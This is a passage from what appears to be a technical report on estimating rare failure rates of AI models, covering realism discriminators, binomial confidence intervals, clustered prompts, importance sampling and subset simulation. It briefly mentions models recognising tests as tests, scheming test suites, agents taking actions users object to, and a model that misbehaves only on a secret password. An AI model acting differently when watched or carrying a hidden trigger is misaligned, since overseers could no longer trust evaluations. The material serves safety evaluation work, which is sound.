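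The discriminator received a prefix with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Random guessing would pick the simulated continuation half the time. The discriminator picked it in 11.6% of pairs without the extra resources and in 49.5% with all of them. In OpenAI's later simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

Both continuations followed the same real prefix, so the test does not show whether a set of prefixes has the right mix. It also measures an average. If 1 simulated continuation in 1,000 were so crude that it always lost, the share of wins would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, yet all the rare failures could be among those crude continuations. A result near 50% may also mean only that the discriminator is poor. Ivanov says his set of scheming tests, LURE, is indistinguishable from production data, but that claim covers only the discriminators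 he tried.

A discriminator can also supply weights. If the real and synthetic sets are equally large and the discriminator assigns an input a probability c of being real, the input's weight is c / (1 − c). This works only if the two sets overlap. GPT-5.2 classified nearly every conventional test as a test, so most such inputs would get weights close to zero and a few would dominate the estimate. Weighting by listed properties avoids this problem but assumes that a test's recognisable style does not affect the model's behaviour.

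Automated auditing tools can use a related check, a realism filter. In Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, one model invents multi-turn conversations to test another. A realism filter has a model rate each planned message or scenario for plausibility, then rewrites or drops those rated low. This can remove obvious signs of a test, but the filter judges inputs one at a time and doesn't measure how common they are. If it dropped 80% of the inputs with both A and B from the equal-parts suite, they would still make up 6.25% of what remained, against 0.1% in real use. The failure rate would be 1.26%, 42 times too high. A stricter filter might drop all of them, and the suite would miss the failure completely. Real users also send odd messages, which a filter may reject as implausible.

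Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri's ranking of 11 models with one based on replies to WildChat prompts, and the two were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97). They say the WildChat ranking may reflect a general tendency that extends to serious misbehaviour. But they suggest that common failures, such as invented facts, may largely determine Petri's overall scores.

### New uses without logs

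A new product has no logs from which to draw inputs or estimate shares. Its developer can still report the conditional rates and work out how common a combination would have to be to matter. If the system fails on 20% of inputs with both properties, and the developer will accept at most 1 failure in 100,000 turns from this source, the combination must occur in no more than 1 in 20,000 turns. People who know the intended users may be able to judge whether that is plausible, even if they can't estimate the share.

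Logs from a similar product or an internal trial can narrow the range. OpenAI has simulated how its own staff use coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 would, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. In a simulation of this kind, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this result as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety for customers, because staff and customers use the agents differently.

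A limited release can then provide the first real logs. If the developer has kept the results for each combination, it can reweight them by the shares observed in the logs without running the suite again. Only combinations that appear in the logs but not in the suite need new tests. Early users may be more expert or more adventurous than later ones, so the shares need updating as the audience grows.

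## Sampling directly and stating the uncertainty

The simplest way to estimate an exceedance probability is to draw inputs from the stated distribution, run the system once on each, and count how many runs reach the threshold. If k of n runs reach it, the estimate is k/n. In 1,000 runs each, system A never reached threshold 7 and system B reached it 10 times. Another 1,000 runs would probably give different counts, so each estimate needs a confidence interval. A procedure for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The share that actually do is the procedure's coverage, which can be far below 95% for rare events.

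### Why the usual error bar fails

The textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, treats the estimate as normally distributed:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = k/n.

For A, which had no events in 1,000 runs, this interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the event is impossible. With one event in 1,000 runs, it goes from −0.10% to 0.30%, even though a rate can't be negative. The formula calculates the interval's width from the observed count, so when a test happens to produce fewer events than expected, the estimate is too low and the interval is too narrow.

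Adding runs does not reliably improve the normal interval's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculate that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 runs and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because, at 592 runs, the interval for a single event ends just below 0.5% and misses the true rate, and the chance of seeing exactly one event is 15%. Many textbooks allow the normal interval when the expected number of events is at least 5. Even in very large samples that meet this condition, coverage can be as low as 87.5%, and checking the condition requires already knowing the true rate.

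### Exact, Wilson and Jeffreys intervals

The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval uses the binomial distribution directly. If X is the number of events in n runs, the lower limit p_L and upper limit p_U solve

P(X ≥ k | p_L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | p_U) = 0.025.

Software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). With no events, the lower limit is 0.

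The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the estimate. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

The Jeffreys interval comes from a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an event and half a clean run to the data, so the posterior is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and the limits are its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. With no events, the convention is again to set the lower limit to 0.

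| 95% interval, 1,000 runs | 0 events | 1 event | 10 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.38% to 1.62% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.37% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.48% to 1.83% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.38% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.54% to 1.83% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 0.25% | 0.01% to 0.47% | 0.52% to 1.77% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 runs. For more runs, they prefer the simpler Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two runs with the event and two without, then applies the normal-approximation formula. This is sensible for moderate rates, but for 0 events in 1,000 runs it gives an interval of about −0.1% to 0.5%, and a rate cannot be negative.

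The Clopper-Pearson interval always has at least its stated coverage and often has more, so Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider it too wide. For a claim that a dangerous event is rarer than some limit, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. The Jeffreys interval is riskier for this purpose. If the true rate is just above 0.25%, there is an 8% chance that 1,000 runs show no event, in which case the interval lies entirely below the true rate. Wilson's upper limits are close to Clopper-Pearson's, but its lower limits can be too high when there are only one or two events. Wilson and Jeffreys both suit general reporting, where intervals should have about the right coverage on average.

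### What zero events rule out

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. A test with 300 clean runs excludes only rates above 1%, and excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. For system A, the limit is 0.3%. The table lists 0.37% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

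One event raises the 3 to 4.7, two raise it to 6.3 and three to 7.8. A tester who wants to exclude 1 in 100,000 even after seeing one event would need about 474,000 runs, and would have to fix that number beforehand. If the tester instead did 300,000 runs and continued to 474,000 only after seeing exactly one event, a system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

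*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding samples until the uncertainty interval reaches a width set in advance. This saves runs when the outcome is common, but when it is rare, the interval is narrowest if no event has occurred, so tests that by chance have recorded no events stop first.

Drug safety researchers use the same rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that trials did not observe, although it can make an unobserved side effect seem more frequent than it is. The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, so 300 clean runs do not suggest a rate of 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers of a report of zero events should also ask how thorough the detection was. If a grader catches only 60% of real events, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n.

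The rule also applies to each subgroup, using the number of runs in that subgroup. If a tester spreads 3,000 clean runs evenly over 30 combinations of properties, the limit is 0.1% for that mix as a whole but 3% for any one combination, which has only 100 runs.

### Repeated and related prompts

All these formulas assume independent runs. Runs on the same prompt are not independent draws from the distribution of inputs, because they share that prompt's elicitation probability p(x). The within-prompt correlation measures how much this matters:

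ρ = Var(p(x)) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the overall rate. It is 0 if every prompt has the same elicitation probability, and 1 if each prompt produces the event either always or never. With m runs per prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 100 prompts sampled 50 times each, with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between runs of the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 5,000 runs therefore provide as much information as about 5,000/15.7 ≈ 318 independent runs.

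Suppose 1% of prompts produce the event 30% of the time and the rest never do. The overall rate is 0.3%, and ρ is about 0.3. A random set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the risky ones, in which case all 5,000 runs are clean. The rule of three with n = 5,000 would then give an upper limit of 0.06%, a fifth of the true rate. Adjusting for ρ reduces n to 318 and raises the limit to 0.94%. But the tester can't estimate ρ from a test without events, so they must take it from other data or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, in which the 5,000 runs count as 100 and the limit is 3%.

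Different prompts can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. When Miller adjusted for questions that share a passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, a design effect of about 9. Test suites in which a language model writes dozens of variants of one scenario probably have the same problem.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of using variants of the same problem, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by varying details in templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 percentage points. With only 10 templates for the 100 problems, it was 9.2 points, and intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a common correction, raised this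 coverage to 85%. Qiu reached at least 93% by estimating ρ from a separate pilot set and widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect.

The pilot helps because a test with few sources provides little evidence of how much sources differ. In Qiu's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, resampling whole repositories had 0% coverage when all 40 tasks came from one repository. But Qiu's pilots measured common outcomes. For an event that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a pilot of ordinary size would usually contain no events and so give no estimate of ρ.

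### New prompts or more repeats

With J prompts and K runs on each, the variance of the estimated overall rate is

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K] / J.

More prompts reduce the whole expression, but more repeats reduce only the second term in the brackets, so if prompts are freely available, the best plan for a fixed number of runs is one run per prompt. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, ρ = 1/3. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

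Repeats make sense when a new prompt is expensive to write or check. If a prompt costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per prompt is approximately

K = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Suppose a prompt costs as much as 50 runs, ρ is 0.3, and the budget equals the cost of 5,000 runs. The formula then gives K ≈ 11.

| Runs per prompt | Prompts | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
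| 1 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 11 | 82 | 902 | 225 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 159 |

Measuring how much the event rate varies between prompts requires running each prompt more than once. Two runs per prompt are enough to distinguish the extreme cases. In an evaluation with 5,000 prompts and an overall event rate of 1%, about 50 prompts will produce the event twice if 1% of prompts always produce it. If every prompt instead has a 1% chance of producing it on each run, the expected number that produce it twice is 0.5.

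Estimating each prompt's elicitation probability takes far more runs. A prompt with a probability of 1% needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of producing the event at least once. With fewer runs, noise makes the observed rates vary more between prompts than the true probabilities do. If every prompt had a probability of 10%, the rates observed in 20 runs each would have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Running many prompts once and then repeating those that produced the event takes fewer runs. The estimate for each repeated prompt should use only the new runs, because the tester chose the prompt because its first run produced the event.

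### The fixed suite and the wider population

The value of repeats also depends on whether the rate describes a fixed suite of prompts or a wider population of similar ones. NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on all potential questions similar to them. The same distinction applies to event rates. For the fixed suite, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. If the 5,000 runs on 100 prompts show a rate of 2% and ρ is 0.3, the standard error is 0.17 percentage points for the suite and 0.78 for the wider population.

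The standard error is commonly calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population of questions. An exceedance probability under a stated distribution usually needs the wider interval. That interval still applies only to inputs like those in the suite, which may differ from real use.

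NIST also fits generalized linear mixed models, a type of hierarchical model. A simple version for event rates is

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ, with uᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Here pᵢ is prompt i's elicitation probability, the left side is its log-odds, and σ describes the spread between prompts. The model estimates the probabilities for all the prompts together and pulls extreme results based on few runs towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that this approach gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages, but with narrower intervals.

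The extra precision comes from assumptions, and estimates for rare events depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of uᵢ. If the typical prompt has a probability of 0.1% and σ is 2, the average over prompts is about 0.6%, because a few risky prompts account for most of it. An analyst who converts μ back to a probability and reports 0.1% as the overall rate would understate it by a factor of six.

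Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian framework, which can nest repeats within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within broader domains. They recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In its announcement of HiBayES, the Institute says the method showed no meaningful differences between two models in cases where conventional tests had shown significant ones.

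In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks. The average across all tasks, about 78%, mostly reflects the reasoning tasks, so HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues consider this the intuitive answer, but it assumes that coding and reasoning are equally important. An overall rate for real use has to weight each domain by its share of that use.

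The example's priors would also be unsuitable for rare events. The prior for the overall level is a normal distribution on the log-odds scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of its probability between 12% and 88%. If an analyst used it for a single event rate, the most likely rate after 100 clean runs would be about 3%, which is higher than the upper limit from the rule of three. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before seeing the data, which would catch this mistake.

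Their rule for declaring two systems equivalent is a more serious problem. It requires the narrower interval to lie inside the wider one. Two systems with ten clean runs each have identical intervals and would count as equivalent, although their true rates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

### The dispute over error bars

In 2024, few evaluation reports gave any measure of uncertainty. Miller proposed standard errors based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. He included an adjustment for related questions. In 2025, Bowyer and colleagues objected that new, specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommended Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

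Luettgau and colleagues raised similar objections the same year. In a statistics talk, *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, the speaker called Miller's method "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and argued for generalized linear models, which statisticians had used for decades. Miller had stated that the method needs a large number of questions, so much of the dispute is about how many are enough.

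For related questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even Miller's adjusted standard errors gave poor coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with clusters gave correct coverage, but the comparison favoured that model because it had also generated the data. In their tests with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on a normal approximation.

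The title of their paper sets the limit at "a few hundred datapoints", but for rare outcomes the number of events matters more than the number of runs. With 10,000 runs and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a nominal 95% normal interval covers the true rate only 63% of the time, mostly because 37% of such tests produce no events. Their simulations also drew true rates uniformly from 0 to 1, so only about 1% of the simulated systems had rates below 1%. The good average coverage of Wilson and Bayesian intervals in those simulations is therefore weak evidence that they work well for rare outcomes.

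Bayesian methods have become more widely accepted in this debate, though not universally. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package with a frequentist design, but concedes that one of its recommended intervals is evidence for Bayesian methods. It considers the choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods less important than the risk of reporting no uncertainty or running statistics on a judge model's raw scores.

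### Uncertainty for a whole curve

An exceedance curve needs a band that contains the true curve at all thresholds at once. Drawing a separate 95% interval at each threshold does not achieve this, because each interval has its own chance of missing. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a band of constant width,

± √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

For 1,000 runs this is ±4.3 percentage points, too wide to be useful at a rate of 1%.

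If the scale has ten thresholds, a better method for the tail is to compute a 99.5% Clopper-Pearson interval at each one. The chance that any interval misses the true value is then at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%. At threshold 7, the interval is 0 to 0.60% for A and 0.34% to 2.25% for B.

A difference this large between A and B would rarely arise by chance, even though these bands overlap. If the two systems had the same rate, each of the ten events would be equally likely to come from either, and the probability that all ten came from one system would be 2/1,024, or about 0.2%. Multiplying by ten to allow for a choice among ten thresholds gives about 2%.

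That allowance matters when someone picks the threshold after seeing the scores. Ten independent comparisons of two equally good systems, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds share many of their events, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere on a real curve is lower, but usually still above 5%. A team that doesn't know in advance which threshold matters can choose it with half the runs and estimate the rate with the other half.

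Counting runs also gives intervals for quantiles. In a test of 1,000 runs, about 10 should score above the true 99% quantile, and the number is very likely to be between 4 and 17. The interval from the 18th-highest score to the 4th-highest therefore contains the true quantile at least 95% of the time. For B this interval is 3 to 10, which includes the answers from both quantile conventions. For the 99.9% quantile, 1,000 runs give no upper limit below the top of the scale, because there is a 37% chance that no run exceeds the quantile. The highest score can serve as a 95% upper limit only after about 3,000 runs.

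The tail mean follows from the exceedance curve. For scores that can't be negative,

T(α) = (1/α) × the area under min(p(τ), α).

Putting the lower and upper edges of the band into this formula gives an interval for the tail mean. For the worst 1% of runs, the interval is 4 to 7.6 for A and 5.4 to 10 for B. A's upper limit assumes that any events the test missed would score 10, so the method needs a scale with a maximum. If losses have no maximum, a single unseen event could raise the tail mean to any value.

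The bootstrap, which many analysts would use instead, gives an interval from 4 to 4 for A. It draws new samples from the observed runs and recalculates the tail mean for each, and A's observed scores never exceed 4.

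## Estimating events too rare for direct sampling

Direct sampling works well for an event that occurs in 1 run in 100, but it takes a very large number of runs for one that occurs in 1 run in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating such a rate with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs. Two families of methods can produce an estimate with fewer runs. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the change in distribution. Subset simulation reaches the event through a series of milder, more common ones.

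### Importance sampling

Take one fixed prompt. Let t(x) be the probability that the model under test, the target, answers with the text x, and let s(x) be the probability that another model, the sampling model, does so. The tester draws n outputs from the sampling model, grades them, and gives each a weight equal to the likelihood ratio,

w(x) = t(x) / s(x).

The estimate of the prompt's elicitation probability is

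p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if output i shows the event and 0 otherwise. A harmful output that the sampling model produces 1,000 times as often as the target therefore counts as a thousandth of an event. The weights that adjust a synthetic suite to real use work in the same way, except that here the tester distorts the mix on purpose.

The estimate is unbiased because s(x) cancels in the average over the sampling model's outputs:

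Σ s(x) × [t(x) / s(x)] × h(x) = Σ t(x) h(x),

which is the probability that the target produces the event. The cancellation fails if s(x) is zero for a harmful output that the target can produce. The sampling model must therefore have some chance of producing every such output. Otherwise the estimate will settle on a value that is too low, however many samples the tester draws.

Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the sampling model once in 5. If all harmful answers have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 outputs from the sampling model, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate will be 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. Its standard error is 9% of the true value. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million runs for the same precision, 2,500 times as many.

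### When a few weights dominate

That saving depends on the weights being equal. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, X and Y, and the sampling model rarely gives Y.

| Output | Probability under target | Probability under sampling model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, kind X | 0.00006 | 0.1999 | 0.0003 |
| Harmful, kind Y | 0.00004 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

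The true rate is still 0.0001. But 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing no Y, and the estimate is then about 0.00006, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.00005 to 0.00007, which excludes the true rate. If one Y turns up, it adds 0.4/500 = 0.0008, and the estimate is nearly nine times the true rate. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs only one. The reduction in sample size relative to direct sampling also shrinks, from 2,500-fold to about sixfold.

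Weights vary especially widely for long outputs, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token of a 300-token answer is 5% more probable under the target than under the sampling model, the answer's weight is 1.05^300, or about 2 million. A good sampling model therefore has to produce the event often while otherwise staying close to the target.

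Two simple checks help, but neither would catch the missing Y. The first is that the weights of all outputs, including harmless ones, should average about 1, since Σ s(x) × t(x)/s(x) = 1. In the example, they average 0.99996 even without Y. The second is to compute the effective sample size, as for a reweighted suite, but over the harmful outputs alone. It is 1.2 for a sample with 100 outputs of kind X and one Y, which clearly signals a problem, but 100 if the sample has no Y, which makes the estimate look reliable when it isn't.

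A grader's false positives can be just as damaging. A harmless output in the example has a weight of 1.25, so flagging one by mistake adds 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 400 harmless outputs, the chance of at least one such mistake is 33%. Only about 100 outputs are flagged, so a person can read them all, starting with those that have the largest weights.

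### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to fixed prompts, using a deliberately less safe version of the target model to generate the samples. They first used direct sampling to measure how often a model that refuses a harmful request will comply if asked again. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful queries, none disguised to get around the models' training. For each query, they took one greedy output and 10,000 random ones. A judge model scored each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and outputs scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

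| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy output | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on greedy outputs but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 tries. However, the figures in the last column are sensitive to judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the queries. The judge's false-positive rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers was at most about 2 in 100,000, assuming its errors were spread evenly over the queries, but it could have been higher for the other models.

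Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They report that their estimates match those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This saving is much smaller than the 2,500-fold saving of the ideal case, presumably because real weights vary so much. When they made the sampling model more harmful, it produced more events but also differed more from the target, which raised the variance.

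A test of the method compared importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 samples with direct estimates from 10,000. The two agreed for most queries. But a query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 produces only about one event in 10,000 direct samples, and the 95% interval for one event runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out queries for which direct sampling found no events. If a query with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 happens to produce an event, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high, so even a perfect importance-sampling estimate would seem too low. The test is therefore much stronger for probabilities of 1 in 1,000 than for the rarest ones.

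Angell and colleagues also tested the same approach on flattery and invented facts, using two models and 20 innocent but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size tested, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

An elicitation probability can change greatly when a user words the same request differently. Grok-3 wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases for each of 309 queries, and some shifted the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original wording to 28% for the worst paraphrase. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so fresh samples are a fairer test. Angell and colleagues drew 100 direct samples for each of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful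 answer to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of their worst paraphrases. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

A precise estimate for one wording of a question, such as 1 in 8 million, can give false comfort and is of little use to a developer whose users will phrase the question in many ways. To estimate an exceedance probability, the tester has to average such estimates over a sample of realistic wordings, and a few risky wordings may account for nearly all of the result. The estimates can also be used to make forecasts about untested queries.

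The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a proprietary model without the developer's help. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason before answering. Testing longer conversations would also require a simulated user to respond to the model.

### Searching the inputs

Importance sampling can also change the distribution of inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced the problem of estimating these probabilities for language models, which they named "low probability estimation". Earlier researchers had studied a version of the problem for image classifiers. Wu and Hilton used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Spanish words. They estimated how often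 a particular token would be the model's most probable next token, choosing tokens for which this happened on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs.

Wu and Hilton allowed each method 65,536 model calls, too few for direct sampling to produce the event even once in most cases. They tried two importance samplers. One chose the token at each input position separately, favouring tokens that made the event more likely. The other took a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it could make use of combinations of tokens. Choosing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones.

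They also tried methods that don't need to find any input that causes the event. The best of these splits the model's internal state, just before it produces a token, into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs the first part from each input with the second part from every other input, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This method did better than direct sampling but worse than either importance sampler.

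Wu and Hilton still consider such methods promising because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a specified hash is infeasible, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study the same range of probabilities and also work with internal states instead of text.

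Wu and Hilton measured the true rates by running the models on 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a rate of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in that sample, so its "true" rate has a relative standard error of nearly 50%. They also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known rates, and guarded against overfitting by testing each fit on a token left out of it. A tester who doesn't know any true rates can't make this adjustment, which is a bigger obstacle to copying the approach than the sampling error.

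A red team's success rate alone doesn't give a probability under any stated distribution of inputs. The team can obtain one by weighting its findings if it can calculate how likely its search was to pick each input and how likely that input is under the stated distribution.

### Failures that cluster on a few values

Kim and colleagues use importance sampling over inputs to measure very high reliability, such as "five nines" (99.999% correct, or 1 failure in 100,000). They varied the names and numbers in each of nine school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions. Three models answered each version several times, and a version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

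The failures clustered on a few values. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

To exploit these patterns, Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw problems with every value equally likely and run the model on them.
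2. Keep the failures, weight them by their likelihood ratios, and count how often each value occurs among them.
3. Move the sampling distribution part of the way towards those frequencies.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then use the resulting distribution for importance sampling.

The tester can compute the weights without access to the model's internals, because the tester knows how likely each problem is under both distributions. Importance sampling over inputs therefore works on proprietary models too.

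The learned distribution may concentrate on one kind of failure and neglect another that the early rounds missed. As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues draw a share λ of the final sample from the original distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, and the variance can't exceed about ten times that of direct sampling with the same number of runs. But a weight of 10 is a million times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, so one such weight can still badly distort an estimate.

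Kim and colleagues' headline result is a 156-fold reduction in the number of runs, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with 16 votes. Four votes on the same problem gave almost no reduction. More votes help because they remove random errors and leave the systematic ones. At λ = 0.1, the reduction was less than fivefold for about three quarters of the combinations of model, problem and number of votes. These results also use the best sample sizes the team found, so a tester who had to choose the sizes in advance would probably reduce the number of runs by less.

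The estimates were checked against a billion simulated runs, which reused 16 to 40 stored answers per problem. This tests the sampling method thoroughly but does not cover possible answers missing from the stored set.

On one problem with 16 votes, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three would score above 99.9% but below 99.999% on that problem, and the worst fails more than twice as often as the best. These rates apply when every value is equally common. If 2/7 came up half as often in the problem about balls, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate there would fall by about 41%.

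### Subset simulation

Suppose a response of 20,000 tokens or more counts as the event, and every such response has also passed 8,000, 2,000 and 900 tokens. Its probability is then a product:

P(≥ 20,000) = P(≥ 900) × P(≥ 2,000 | ≥ 900) × P(≥ 8,000 | ≥ 2,000) × P(≥ 20,000 | ≥ 8,000).

The vertical bar means "given that". If these factors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the probability of the event is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. Each factor is large enough to estimate from a sample of moderate size.

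The difficulty is to obtain a sample of inputs that have already passed a given threshold. With 1,000 inputs per level, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the stated distribution, run the model on each and score the responses.
2. Set the first threshold at the score that the highest-scoring 100 reach. This makes the first factor 0.1.
3. Starting from each of those 100 inputs, propose a slightly changed input, using a rule that preserves the original distribution. Run the model on it. Accept the new input if its response still reaches the threshold, and otherwise count the old input again. Repeat until each of the 100 has a chain of ten inputs.
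4. Set the next threshold at the score that the top 100 of these 1,000 reach, and continue in the same way.
5. When at least 100 of the 1,000 reach the target threshold, use their actual share as the last factor.

In the example, the first level takes 1,000 runs and each of the other three takes 900, for a total of 3,700. Direct sampling with 3,700 runs would find about one event on average and have a 33% chance of finding none.

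The ten inputs in a chain aren't independent, because they descend from one another. The relative standard error of the product would be about 17% if all the inputs at each level were independent, and about 29% if any two inputs in the same chain had a correlation of 0.3. A tester can measure the actual standard error by repeating the whole procedure several times from new starting inputs.

The method needs a score with many levels, because a pass or fail result doesn't show which samples are closer to the rare event. It also works poorly if the worst outcomes do not lie near moderately bad ones. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular password may show no partial misbehaviour when given a nearly correct one, so the scores would not guide the chains towards the correct password.

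Coarse scales can also cause errors when many runs tie at the threshold. Suppose 5% of runs score 9 on a ten-point scale, 25% score 8 and none score 10. The top tenth ends among the 8s, so the threshold is 8, which 30% of runs reach. Multiplying by 0.1 at this level instead of the actual share, 0.3, would make the final estimate three times too low.

### RareTrap and its constructed prompts

Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, uses subset simulation. They tested ten open-weight models for very long and very repetitive outputs, and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for very long outputs only. These failures mostly waste computing power, but they are easy to score on a fine scale.

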